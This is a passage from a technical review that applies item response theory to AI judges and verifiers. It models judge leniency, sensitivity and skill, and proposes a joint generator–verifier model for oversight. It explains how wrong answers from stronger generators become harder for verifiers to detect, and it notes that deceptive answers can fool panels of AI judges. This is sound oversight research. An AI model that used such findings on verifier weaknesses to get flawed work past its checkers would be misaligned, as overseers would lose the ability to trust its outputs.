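The short-answer data contain a bias of this kind. As difficulty rose, the graders increasingly labelled answers of every other type "partially correct or incomplete". They also often marked difficult, partially correct answers as fully correct. The model records only whether a label was right, so an answer can be rated difficult either because it is confusing or because the graders rarely choose its true label.

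Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, made leniency impossible by having the judge choose between two conversations. A language model wrote both conversations about the same document, with a flaw planted in one turn of one of them. The flaw might be an invented answer or a contradiction of something the assistant said earlier. The judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn, and which of seven types of flaw it was. With five turns, a random guess would get all three right one time in 70, compared with one in two for an ordinary verdict.

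They rated 21 judges and the conversation pairs on a single Bradley–Terry scale, where a judge "beats" a pair by getting everything right. This is the Rasch model with judges as test-takers. The judges' ratings ranged from 762 Elo points for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a spread of about 6.9 logits. A random tenth of the verdicts reproduced the ranking with a rank correlation above 0.95.

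The estimated difficulties also helped find bad pairs. Tang and colleagues inspected 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among the hardest, so they dropped the hardest 5% of pairs from the published benchmark. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it also removes the valid pairs that the judges found hardest.

Other biases remained with the forced choice. The weakest judges blamed "evasion" up to 41.6 percentage points more often than they should have. Judges also seemed to do better on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own conversations but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. A single ability per judge can't represent this advantage, because it depends on both the judge and the writer.

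### Using the judge's score as the response

People often use AI judges for work that has no answer key, such as rating summaries from 1 to 5. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, published in 1969, handles ordered scores of this kind. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven AI judges. For each possible score k, the model states that

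logit P(score ≥ k) = a(q − β_k)

Here q is the quality of the answer, a is the discrimination, and β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of awarding k or more. If a = 2 and β_4 = 0.5, an answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4.

In this model, the answer being judged takes the place of the test-taker. The "items" are four versions of the judge's instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all four share the same q. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to each judge separately, so q is the answer's quality as reflected in that judge's scores, and the model has no parameter for the judge's skill.

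They assessed the judges on two measures. The first, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between answers rather than from uncertainty in the estimates. They required it to be at least 0.7. For the second, prompt consistency, they calculated how much estimated quality varies among answers that received the same score, and repeated this for each version of the instructions. They required the standard deviation of the results across versions to be at most 10% of their mean.

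No judge met both standards on every criterion. When rating summaries, GPT-4o met both for relevance, fluency and consistency with the source, but its variation across prompts was 29% for coherence. It varied much less than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on fluency (6% against 60%) but more on coherence (29% against 6%), so the evidence is mixed for Choi and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more consistent on text.

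More detailed instructions often improved consistency. On three criteria for judging conversations, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised every judge's reliability to at least 0.90.

A judge can do well on both measures and still be wrong. One that scored every summary by its length, for example, would be very consistent. The image judges came close to being consistent but wrong. Their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores for individual images had almost no correlation with human scores. On text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5.

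Choi and colleagues also compared the distribution of quality estimates from AI judges with that from people. This can miss serious errors, because two judges can produce the same distribution of scores while disagreeing about which answers deserve the high ones. The comparison for individual answers is a better measure of judging skill.

### Estimating how severe a judge is

In exams marked by people, some examiners give lower marks than others for the same work. Many-facet Rasch models estimate this difference, adding a term for every feature of the marking process that might shift a score. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the following version for summaries rated from 1 to 5:

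ln[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = q − s − m − τ_c

Here q is the quality of the summary, s is the judge's severity, and m is the strictness of the criterion, such as fluency or relevance. The threshold τ_c is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one up. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. If a judge who is one logit more severe gives that summary one of those two scores, it will be a 4 27% of the time.

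Estimating how strict each judge is can make for a fairer comparison between a system rated by a strict judge and one rated by a lenient judge, provided enough judges have rated the same answers. If a judge rated only one set of answers and nobody else rated them, low scores could mean either that the answers were poor or that the judge was strict.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking with preregistered hypotheses, found that AI judges differ greatly in severity. On essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Correlations with human scores, which people often use to choose a judge, did not reveal these differences. On another collection of essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of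 the scale, while those of the AI judges were spread over 15–33% of it.

Researchers can also compare AI raters with people on a scale set by human ratings alone. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did this with ratings of hate speech. It held fixed the scores and item difficulties estimated from human ratings, then estimated each AI rater's severity. All the AI raters were less severe than the median human, and models from the same company could differ a lot.

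The many-facet model separates a judge's leniency from the quality of the answers, but it does not measure the judge's skill. It assumes that every judge's scores respond equally strongly to quality. An erratic judge will fit the model badly, which psychometricians detect by comparing its scores with the expected ones. But the model has no parameter for how erratic a judge is.

Severity may not be constant for one judge. In an exploratory analysis for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores, on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The judges' scores rose too slowly with quality, so subtracting one number from all of a judge's scores can't correct them.

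### Estimating how sensitive a judge is to quality

Comparing answers in pairs removes severity from the problem, since a judge that marks everything down by the same amount will still prefer the same answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, gave each judge a sensitivity γ to differences in quality:

logit P(judge prefers i to j) = γ(qᵢ − qⱼ)

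In their application, i and j are language models whose responses the judge compares. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets γ to 1 for every judge. As γ approaches zero, the judge's choices become nearly random, and the fit gives them little weight. In one panel of eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a sensitivity γ of 3.51 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.046. If two models were half a unit apart, the Kimi model would prefer the better one about 85% of the time and the DeepSeek model about 51%.

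Xu and colleagues proved that these quantities are identified without an answer key, apart from the choice of scale. Suppose another set of values, γ′ and q′, gives the same probability for every judge and pair. The logits must then agree:

γ(qᵢ − qⱼ) = γ′(q′ᵢ − q′ⱼ)

For any pair whose scores differ, rearranging the equation gives γ/γ′ = (q′ᵢ − q′ⱼ)/(qᵢ − qⱼ). The right-hand side doesn't involve the judge, so γ/γ′ is the same number, *a*, for every judge. All differences in q′ must then be *a* times the corresponding differences in q. The only changes that preserve the predicted preferences are therefore shifting all the scores by a constant and multiplying them by *a* while dividing the sensitivities by *a*.

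Requiring the scores to average zero and the sensitivities to have a geometric mean of 1 fixes the scale. The theorem requires at least two models to differ in quality, because otherwise every judge would appear to choose at random.

The number a could still be negative, which would reverse the ranking and the sign of every sensitivity without changing the predictions. Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all sensitivities are positive, so "better" in effect means whatever the judges tend to prefer. They warn that sensitivity measures how well a judge discriminates along the model's learned ranking, not objective correctness. For example, if most of a panel prefers confident mistakes, the one judge that notices them will appear to have low sensitivity.

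Weighting judges by sensitivity brought rankings closer to human opinion. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 0.996 with the weights and 0.970 without them. In simulations, the unweighted model became more confident in wrong estimates as data accumulated.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving each judge a single sensitivity doesn't capture disagreement about which answer is better. In its example, a coding expert and two general-purpose judges compare a correct but terse program, a polished program with a fatal bug, and an incomplete one. The expert ranks the correct program first, while the others prefer the polished one. Pooling the three judges gives the correct program only a 31% chance of beating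 the polished one, and collecting more votes makes this conclusion look more certain. Adjusting the sensitivities doesn't help, because the expert ranks the programs in a different order.

Their model therefore adds a term for systematic disagreement between judges, which must be unrelated to the consensus ranking. On three public datasets, it predicted unseen preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more accurately than the model with sensitivities alone. In the coding example, the added term would capture the expert's disagreement, but the program with the bug would still rank higher in the consensus. Establishing that the expert is right requires outside information, such as the results of running the programs.

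The equations can include known biases in the same way. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) combined a many-facet model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for preferences, to estimate the same abilities from both kinds of data. They added terms for the position and length of a response, and for whether the judge and the model being judged come from the same company. In data judged by GPT-4, the company effect was 0.41 logits, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% preference. They give no margin of error for this figure. Favouritism is also hard to distinguish from real superiority unless judges from other companies compare the same models.

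The designs differ in what they estimate about a judge, and in what happens to leniency:

| Design | What it estimates about the judge | Needs known right answers | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model of right and wrong verdicts | How often it matches the key, allowing for difficulty | Yes | Mixed with skill |
| Pairs with a planted flaw | How well it finds the flaw | Yes | Removed by the forced choice |
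| Graded response model | How consistently it scores | No | Appears in the score thresholds |
| Many-facet Rasch model | How severe it is | No | Estimated separately |
| Judge-aware Bradley–Terry model | How closely it follows the panel's shared ranking | No | Cancels out |

Only the designs with known right answers measure skill at detecting errors. Among these, designs with planted flaws prevent a judge's leniency from affecting the result, but they test only whether the judge can tell which of two answers is better. An overseer must often decide whether to accept a single answer, and that decision depends on both skill and leniency. Estimating both requires answers whose correctness is known and a model with separate parameters for skill and leniency.

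### Do people and AI judges find the same answers hard?

If AI judges and people struggle with the same answers, the ones people find hard to judge could show where AI judges need more supervision. Cong and colleagues tested whether they do, using 1,600 news summaries, each rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted one many-facet model to ratings from eight people and another to ratings from the 17 open AI models that had graded the students' answers.

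They measured what they call residual hardness, which is the average absolute difference between the judges' actual scores and the model's expected scores for each summary and criterion. The expected scores already account for the summary's quality, each judge's severity and the criterion's strictness, so a large residual means that the judges' scores deviated for some other reason.

People and AI judges agreed moderately about quality (correlation 0.37) but less about residual hardness (0.15). Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but for hardness it was still only 0.09.

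The differences between AI judges and people depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard if its residual was above the median for that group of judges. 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the AI judges, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people. Judging consistency means checking a summary's claims against the article, so it is the criterion most like verification. Simple features of the texts, such as their length and the number of digits, weakly predicted which cases were easy for people and hard for AI judges (AUC 0.63).

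Noise must account for some of the low correlation, because each human figure averages only eight ratings. Noise would not easily explain why consistency was harder for the AI judges and coherence was harder for people. The gap on consistency between the experts and the largest models was 26 percentage points, slightly wider than in the full data.

These results cover only relatively small models and one set of summaries. Residual hardness also measures erratic scoring rather than error. If all 17 judges gave a misleading summary top marks, the fitted model would give the summary a high quality estimate, the residuals would be small, and the summary would look easy to judge.

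## How can one model describe generators and verifiers together?

A joint model needs one equation for whether the generator's answer is right and two for the verifier's verdict, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, because a verifier can be good at accepting right answers but bad at rejecting wrong ones. The equations below combine published parts with a few new links, so the numbers calculated from them are illustrations rather than findings.

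### One equation for answers and two for verdicts

The Rasch model covers the generator's answers. For generator g and item i:

logit P(right) = θ_g − b_i

The simplest way to include a verifier is to subtract its severity from the same formula, as many-facet Rasch models do for raters. But Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) point out in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* that this assumes all raters are competent, because under the model every rater is more likely to pass a better student.

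The hierarchical rater model, which they also describe, avoids this by treating marking as two steps. An item response model first gives the chance that the student's work truly belongs in a category, such as "right". A signal detection model then gives the chance of each verdict given that category. Its criterion sets the rater's severity, and its slope sets how strongly the verdict depends on the true category.

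With only two categories, we can code a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and choose the signs so that a higher λ means more acceptance. The second step is then

logit P(accept) = λ_v + φ_v × (+1 or −1)

The logit of verifier v accepting an answer is λ + φ if the answer is right and λ − φ if it is wrong, so the logit of rejecting a wrong answer is φ − λ. A verifier with φ = 1.5 and λ = 1 would accept 92% of right answers but reject only 62% of wrong ones. With the same φ and λ = 0, both rates would be 82%.

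So far the item makes no difference to the verdict. Adding a difficulty to each equation, and an effect of the generator on the detection of errors, gives the full model:

logit TPR = λ_v + φ_v − r_i

logit TNR = −λ_v + φ_v − e_i − γθ_g

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_g | The generator's ability to answer |
| b_i | How hard the item is to answer correctly |
| φ_v | The verifier's ability, which raises both the TPR and the TNR |
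| λ_v | The verifier's leniency, which raises the TPR and lowers the TNR |
| r_i | How hard it is to see that a right answer to the item is right |
| e_i | How hard it is to see that a wrong answer to the item is wrong, before counting the generator's strength |
| γ | How much harder wrong answers become to detect when the generator's ability rises by 1 |

(The γ here has nothing to do with the judge sensitivity for which the judge-aware Bradley–Terry model uses the same letter.)

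The generator effect reflects the finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that weaker generators' errors are easier to detect. Leaving the generator out of the first equation is a simplification, because a strong generator might also explain its right answers more clearly, which would make them easier to accept.

Psychometricians call this a multidimensional model. Chen and colleagues describe how test designers can use a table called a Q-matrix to record which items measure which abilities. Here, answers measure θ, and verdicts measure φ and λ. The generator effect complicates this division because the verdict on a wrong answer also depends on the θ of the system that wrote it.

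### Linking the difficulty of checking to the difficulty of answering

The model so far has three unrelated difficulties for each item. To forecast how checking will go on harder tasks, we need some relationship between them, and the simplest is a pair of straight lines:

r_i = ρ0 + ρ1·b_i

e_i = ε0 + ε1·b_i

The constants ρ0 and ε0 are the difficulties of recognising right answers and detecting wrong ones when b = 0. The slopes ρ1 and ε1 are how much these difficulties rise with each extra unit of b, the difficulty of answering the item. If ρ1 = 0.5, each extra unit of b multiplies the odds of accepting a right answer by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. A slope of 0 means harder items are no harder to check, and a slope of 1 means checking gets harder as fast as answering does. Similarly, if γ = 0.5, each extra unit of generator ability multiplies the odds of rejecting a wrong answer by about 0.61.

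In this example, the verifier has φ = 1.5 and λ = 0, ρ1 and γ are both 0.5, and the other constants are zero. When a generator with θ = 2 answers an item with b = 2, the logits of the verifier's TPR and TNR are both 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so both rates are 0.62. The last column gives the precision calculated from the generator's accuracy and these two rates.

| Task difficulty b | Generator ability θ | Generator's accuracy | TPR | TNR | Precision |
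|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The generator is right half the time in both the top and bottom rows. If developers gave a system harder tasks as it improved, its accuracy could stay at 50% while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 18% to 38%. Developers who looked only at accuracy might conclude that little had changed.

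The middle rows show something less obvious. The verifier's leniency λ is zero throughout, yet it looks strict with the weak generator on hard tasks and lenient with the strong generator on easy ones. We can measure leniency by taking half the difference between the two logits:

½(logit TPR − logit TNR) = λ_v + ½(e_i + γθ_g − r_i)

This is −0.5 in the second row and +0.5 in the third, so a leniency measured on one set of tasks and generators would not apply to another unless the terms in the bracket cancelled.

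The equations also have a defect when items are hard. If ρ1 and ε1 are both 1 and γ is 0, the same verifier has a TPR and a TNR of 0.38 each on an item at b = 2, which is worse than a coin toss. A verifier that can't follow a solution should end up guessing. Rates this low make sense only if the wrong answers look more convincing than the right ones, which does happen with tempting mistakes. A fuller model would need a floor for guessing, like the one in the 3PL model.

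### What simpler versions would mean for oversight

Suppose that checking and answering use a single ability. The verifier's φ is then a linear function of its own θ:

φ_v = α0 + α1·θ_v

A verifier's score on an ordinary benchmark would then be enough to predict its skill at checking. If α1 also happened to equal γ, the detection of errors would depend only on the gap between the two systems:

logit TNR = −λ_v + α0 − e_i − γ(θ_g − θ_v)

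With α0 = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and the other terms zero, a verifier would catch 82% of the wrong answers of a generator as able as itself, 62% if the generator were 2 units ahead, and 38% if it were 4 units ahead. Overseers could keep up only by getting better at the tasks or by finding tasks whose errors are easier to detect.

Researchers have tried a version of this on students who mark each other's work. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, analysed about 63,000 peer grades from two runs of an online course. One of their models made a grader's reliability a linear function of the grader's own score. They compared it with a freer model that gave each grader a separate reliability, and with a simpler one that corrected only for each grader's tendency to mark high or low. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

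| Method | First course | Second course |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the peer grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Correcting for each grader's bias only | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Bias and a separate reliability for each grader | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Bias and a reliability tied to the grader's own score | 5.30 | 4.73 |

The single-ability version did best, but this is weak evidence that marking and doing the coursework depend on the same ability. The researchers typically had only four or five grades to estimate each grader's reliability, which favours models with fewer parameters. Most of the improvement came from correcting for bias, the counterpart of leniency.

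Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, model each student's average performance and consistency as an examinee, and their bias and reliability as a grader. The model lets all four be correlated and estimates the correlations from the grades, so we can see whether better students are also more reliable graders. We could treat AI systems similarly by assuming that each system's θ, φ and λ come from a joint distribution. A system's answers would then help to estimate its checking ability, but only as much as the correlation justified. That correlation may be imperfect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which applied item response theory to tasks involving proofs, warns that checking a proof may use a different ability from writing one.

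Using a single difficulty per item is another possible simplification, and the two straight lines above already assume it. They imply that items equally hard to answer are equally hard to check, which can't be true of a sudoku and a long sum with the same b. Letting each r_i and e_i deviate from its line would fix this but add parameters. With 15 systems in both roles and 1,000 items, the linked model has 1,050 parameters, before any constraints that fix the scales. Giving every item three unrelated difficulties raises this to 3,046. If the deviations turned out to be small, overseers could predict where checking would fail from how often generators fail, without testing any verifiers on those items.

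The last simplification is to set γ to zero, so that wrong answers to the same item are equally detectable whichever generator wrote them. Developers could then test a verifier on a weak generator's mistakes and expect the same rejection rate for a strong generator's mistakes on the same items. The verifier's overall rejection rate could still be lower for the strong generator. Suppose half the items have b = 0 and half have b = 4, with φ = 1.5, ε1 = 0.5, and λ, ε0 and γ at zero. The verifier rejects 82% of wrong answers to the easy items and 38% of wrong answers to the hard ones. Overall, it rejects 53% of wrong answers from a generator with θ = 0 but 39% from a generator with θ = 4, because nearly all of the stronger generator's mistakes are on hard items. A lower rejection rate for stronger generators therefore does not by itself show that they make subtler mistakes on a given item.

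To separate these explanations, researchers need different generators' work on the same items. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of AI judges, had GPT-4o and a Claude model produce test cases for the same items. Every judge scored lower on Claude's cases, by 17.8 percentage points on average, although an automatic check by GPT-4o had rated the two sets as equally subtle. The judges ranked mostly the same on both sets, as they should if γ is the same for every verifier. The exception was in detecting omissions, where the two rankings correlated at only 0.25, but the judges' scores on Claude's cases were too close together to rank them reliably.

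With only two generators, the study can't show whether the difference is due to the generator's ability or to something else about how it writes. Using the term γθ_g means assuming that the difference comes from ability. It would be safer to estimate a separate effect for each generator and then check whether that effect rises with θ.

### Fitted models that rate systems in two roles

The closest fitted model for AI systems concerns communication rather than checking. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, gave one language model an arithmetic expression to turn into a word problem, and asked another to recover the expression from the word problem alone. They tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions. In words, their model is:

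logit P(expression recovered) = baseline + reader's skill + writer's clarity − difficulty of the expression

Each system gets two fitted abilities, clarity as a writer and skill as a reader. With the published estimates, Phi-4 writing to itself would succeed 40% of the time on an expression of medium difficulty and 18% of the time on a hard one. Including expression difficulty reduced the log-loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.44 to 0.38. Clarity varied about twice as much between systems as reading skill did, with standard deviations of 1.93 and 0.98.

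Generator and verifier ability are closely related but not the same. The correlation between them, calculated from the published estimates, is about 0.86. Gemma-3-27B, for example, was an above-average verifier (0.36) but a poor generator (−1.74).

The results also give a reason to doubt purely additive models, which predict that every reader will find the same writers easiest to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong reader, recovered 92.9% of the expressions from word problems written by GPT-5 and 62.9% from those written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model and a weak reader, did worse with GPT-5's problems (1.9%) than with Claude Haiku 4.5's (7.2%). If something similar happens in checking, using a single γ for all verifiers would be wrong, and the error would matter most when a weak verifier oversees a strong generator.

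*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rates models on both solving mathematics problems and writing them. Each of 19 models wrote 30 problems, and the other 18 tried to solve them. After excluding 11 faulty problems, the researchers fitted a Rasch model to 10,062 attempts at the remaining 559. They fixed the scale by setting Grok 4.1 Fast at 1,500 Elo points. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote, calculated after the fit rather than estimated as a parameter.

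| Model | Rating as solver | Rating as author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 2,268 | 1,473 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2,214 | 1,624 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1,950 | 1,020 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1,264 | 1,226 |

Across the 19 models, the published author and solver ratings correlate at about 0.60. Grok 4.20 was the weakest author but a fairly strong solver, and Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the weakest solver but about average as an author.

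The author ratings are less reliable than the solver ratings. On 39% of the problems, every solver was right, and the Rasch model alone would estimate those problems to be infinitely easy. A penalty on extreme difficulties keeps the estimates finite, so the average difficulty of an author's problems depends partly on how strong a penalty the researchers chose.

MathDuels has no parameter for a verifier's ability to judge answers, which is a different skill from setting problems. A single model, GPT-5.4, decides which problems are faulty and which answer is correct. When the researchers repeated this step for 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two verifiers agreed on 97.5% of the decisions to exclude a problem. They chose different answers to two problems, and each was wrong about one of them.

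MathDuels suggests a way to study the generator effect. It rates each model as an author by the average difficulty of its problems for other models. One could similarly fit a detection difficulty for every wrong answer, average these difficulties for each generator over a common set of items, and regress the averages on the generators' θ. The slope would estimate γ.

### A model with leniency and deceptive answers

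Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, comes closer to the verdict side of the joint model. The paper asks how to divide a fixed computing budget between generating more answers and checking them more often, and introduces a planning method called SPLIT. One version of SPLIT uses an item response model of the judges, with a leniency for each judge, a deceptiveness for each candidate answer and an effect for each task. In additive form, this would be:

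logit P(accept) = judge's leniency + answer's deceptiveness + task effect

Here each answer has its own deceptiveness, whereas γθ_g gives all of a generator's wrong answers to an item the same effect. Modelling answers separately seems worthwhile, because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on one benchmark fooled at least six of the eight AI judges. However, judges in this model differ only in leniency. It has no counterpart to φ, so it can't describe one judge as better than another at telling right answers from wrong ones.

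Iyengar tested the versions of SPLIT on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and to GPQA's science questions. Each version learned from half of the tasks, then chose how many answers to generate and how many judge calls to spend on each answer in the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each plan fell short of the best plan in hindsight:

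| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Item response model of the judges | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reusing the answers and verdicts of the known tasks | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Assuming that judge calls are independent | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always using nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The item response model chose much better than the method that treated repeated calls as independent, but overall it was no better than reusing the known tasks' answers and verdicts (p = 0.93 for the difference).

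It was much worse at forecasting how much checking would help. On GPQA, Iyengar compared taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls with relying on one. The gains in success, in percentage points, were:

| Answers generated per task | Real gain | Item response model | Reusing the known tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.6 |

The item response model forecast at least twice the real gain every time. A model that overestimates gains can still choose well, because choosing only requires ranking the plans correctly. Oversight often requires accurate estimates too, since someone deciding whether to rely on a verifier at all needs to know how many of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

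A still simpler version of SPLIT that used the same judge error rates for every task overstated the gains by about as much. Iyengar attributes its error to the link between the judges' accuracy and task difficulty. On GPQA, the judges' TPR and FPR both varied with difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65. Reusing the known tasks preserves this link. The item response model includes an effect for each task but apparently doesn't tie that effect to how often the generator solves the task, which may be why it did little better than the simpler version.

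The slopes ρ1 and ε1 would provide that link, but they would need opposite signs to fit the GPQA result. As difficulty changed, the TPR and FPR rose or fell together, so the judges became more lenient or stricter rather than simply less accurate. Whether adding the slopes would correct the forecasts is untested.

None of the published models has all the parts of the joint model:

| Model | Ability to produce work | Skill in judging or reading it | Leniency | Producer's effect on judging | Same systems in both roles |
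|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rater model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mignemi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suau and colleagues | Yes | Reading only | No | Yes | Yes |
| MathDuels | Yes | No | No | No | As solvers and authors |
| Iyengar | No | No | Yes | For each answer | No |

The hierarchical rater model needs the fewest additions: the generator effect, separate difficulties for right and wrong answers, and support for systems that both answer and judge. In education, users of the model usually have to infer the true category of each piece of work from the raters' verdicts. AI benchmarks come with answer keys, so fitting the model to their data should be easier.

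## Which parameters can the data determine?

A parameter is identified if unlimited data from a given design would determine its value. Testing more models makes a noisy estimate more precise, but it can't help when two different sets of values predict exactly the same data. Whether this happens in the joint model depends on which verifiers judge which answers, and on the model's three equations:

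logit P(right) = θ_g − b_i

logit TPR = λ_v + φ_v − r_i

logit TNR = −λ_v + φ_v − e_i − γθ_g

The derivations below follow from these equations, and their worked numbers are illustrations unless they come from a named study.

### The zero points of the scales

Because the zero point of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, researchers fix it by convention. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (Paganin, Paciorek and colleagues, 2021) lists several options, such as setting the average ability to zero, making the difficulties sum to zero, or fixing the abilities of two test-takers, a popular choice in political science.

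The joint model needs three such conventions, because there are three ways to change its parameters without changing any prediction. For any number c, one can:

- add c to every θ and b, and subtract γc from every e
- add c to every φ, r and e
- add c to every λ and r, and subtract c from every e

The table starts with one verifier, one item and a generator with θ = 0, then applies the second and third changes with c = 1:

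| | φ | λ | r | e | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Second change | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Third change | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The verifier's φ exceeds the generator's θ by 1.5 in the first row and by 2.5 in the second, and neither difference is meaningful. Both abilities are in logits, but their zero points are unrelated, so we can't say how much more able a verifier is than a generator until we choose an anchor. The difference in φ between two verifiers is meaningful, because the second change raises both values equally.

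The log diagnostic odds ratio also survives all three changes:

logit TPR − logit FPR = 2φ_v − r_i − e_i − γθ_g

It is 1.5 in every row of the table. This suggests a way to anchor the scale. If we set the average r and average e over a reference set of items to zero, and also set a reference generator's θ to zero, then a verifier's φ is half its average log diagnostic odds ratio on that set. Two research groups that each set the average φ of their own verifiers to zero can't compare their results unless they share some verifiers or items.

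Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, prove that fixing the zero point of a 2PL model, which gives each item its own discrimination, leaves only the scale undetermined. For example, doubling every discrimination and halving every ability and difficulty doesn't change the model's predictions. There are two exceptions. If an item has zero discrimination, its difficulty drops out of the formula and could take any value. If all the test-takers have the same ability, each item has a separate undetermined scale. A panel of nearly identical verifiers would come close to the second exception, so it would provide little information about how steeply verdicts depend on ability.

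Their proof relies on hypothetical repetitions of the same test with the same test-takers. This would be odd for people, who remember the questions, but it resembles sampling repeatedly from AI systems.

### Lenient verifiers or agreeable items

The third change is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether AI judges are too lenient. Suppose a panel of verifiers accepts 90% of the right answers to a set of items but rejects only 60% of the wrong ones. Leaving out the generator effect, half the difference between the two logits is

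½(logit TPR − logit TNR) = λ_v + ½(e_i − r_i) = 0.9

The verifiers may have an average leniency of 0.9, or their average leniency may be zero and wrong answers to these items may be 1.8 logits harder to judge than right ones. We could not tell which is true however many verdicts we collected from this panel on these items. The data do determine which verifiers are more lenient than others and which items have their answers accepted more readily.

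Both explanations predict the same verdicts when the same verifiers judge the same kind of item, so the ambiguity is harmless there. It becomes a problem when a result is applied to new verifiers or new items with no overlap, because the first explanation attributes the pattern to the verifiers and the second attributes it to the items. In the linked version of the model, where r = ρ0 + ρ1·b and e = ε0 + ε1·b, setting ρ0 and ε0 to zero removes the ambiguity by assuming that right and wrong answers are equally easy to judge when b = 0 and θ = 0.

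### Rotating the abilities

In models with several abilities, one can also rotate the abilities and the item slopes together without changing the distribution of the data, as Chen and colleagues explain in their review of item response theory.

The verdict equations provide a simple example. Define s = φ + λ and t = φ − λ. Then

logit TPR = s_v − r_i

logit TNR = t_v − e_i − γθ_g

These make the same predictions as before, but each verifier now has a skill at accepting right answers and a skill at rejecting wrong ones, instead of an ability and a leniency. We can't tell from the verdicts which pair is more basic, but the choice affects how a result is described. Suppose s and t are uncorrelated across verifiers, with variances of 4 and 1. Then φ and λ have a correlation of 0.6. A researcher could report that abler verifiers tend to be more lenient, when the correlation arises only because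 the verifiers differ more in their TPR than in their TNR.

A Q-matrix removes this freedom by fixing some slopes at zero. The joint model assumes that whether an answer is right depends on θ alone. Under that assumption, data on systems that act as both generator and verifier determine the correlation between θ and φ, and shifting the zero points doesn't change it. The data can also show whether φ varies among systems with the same θ, which is what matters when choosing a verifier. They can't distinguish two correlated abilities from one general ability plus a separate skill at checking, because these are the same model written in two ways.

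### Data that record only who won

Some datasets record whether an answer survived checking but not whether it was right. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, designed such a benchmark for a future in which people can no longer fully grade the strongest systems' work. Eight language models each had to write a question and an answer to it in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question counted only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The others then tried the question, and the author either accepted each answer or pointed out a specific flaw in it. Other models ruled on each criticism, and people decided the cases where those models weren't unanimous.

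The researchers call their model bipartite, because each system has two strengths:

logit P(answer survives) = answerer's strength − author's strength − question's deviation

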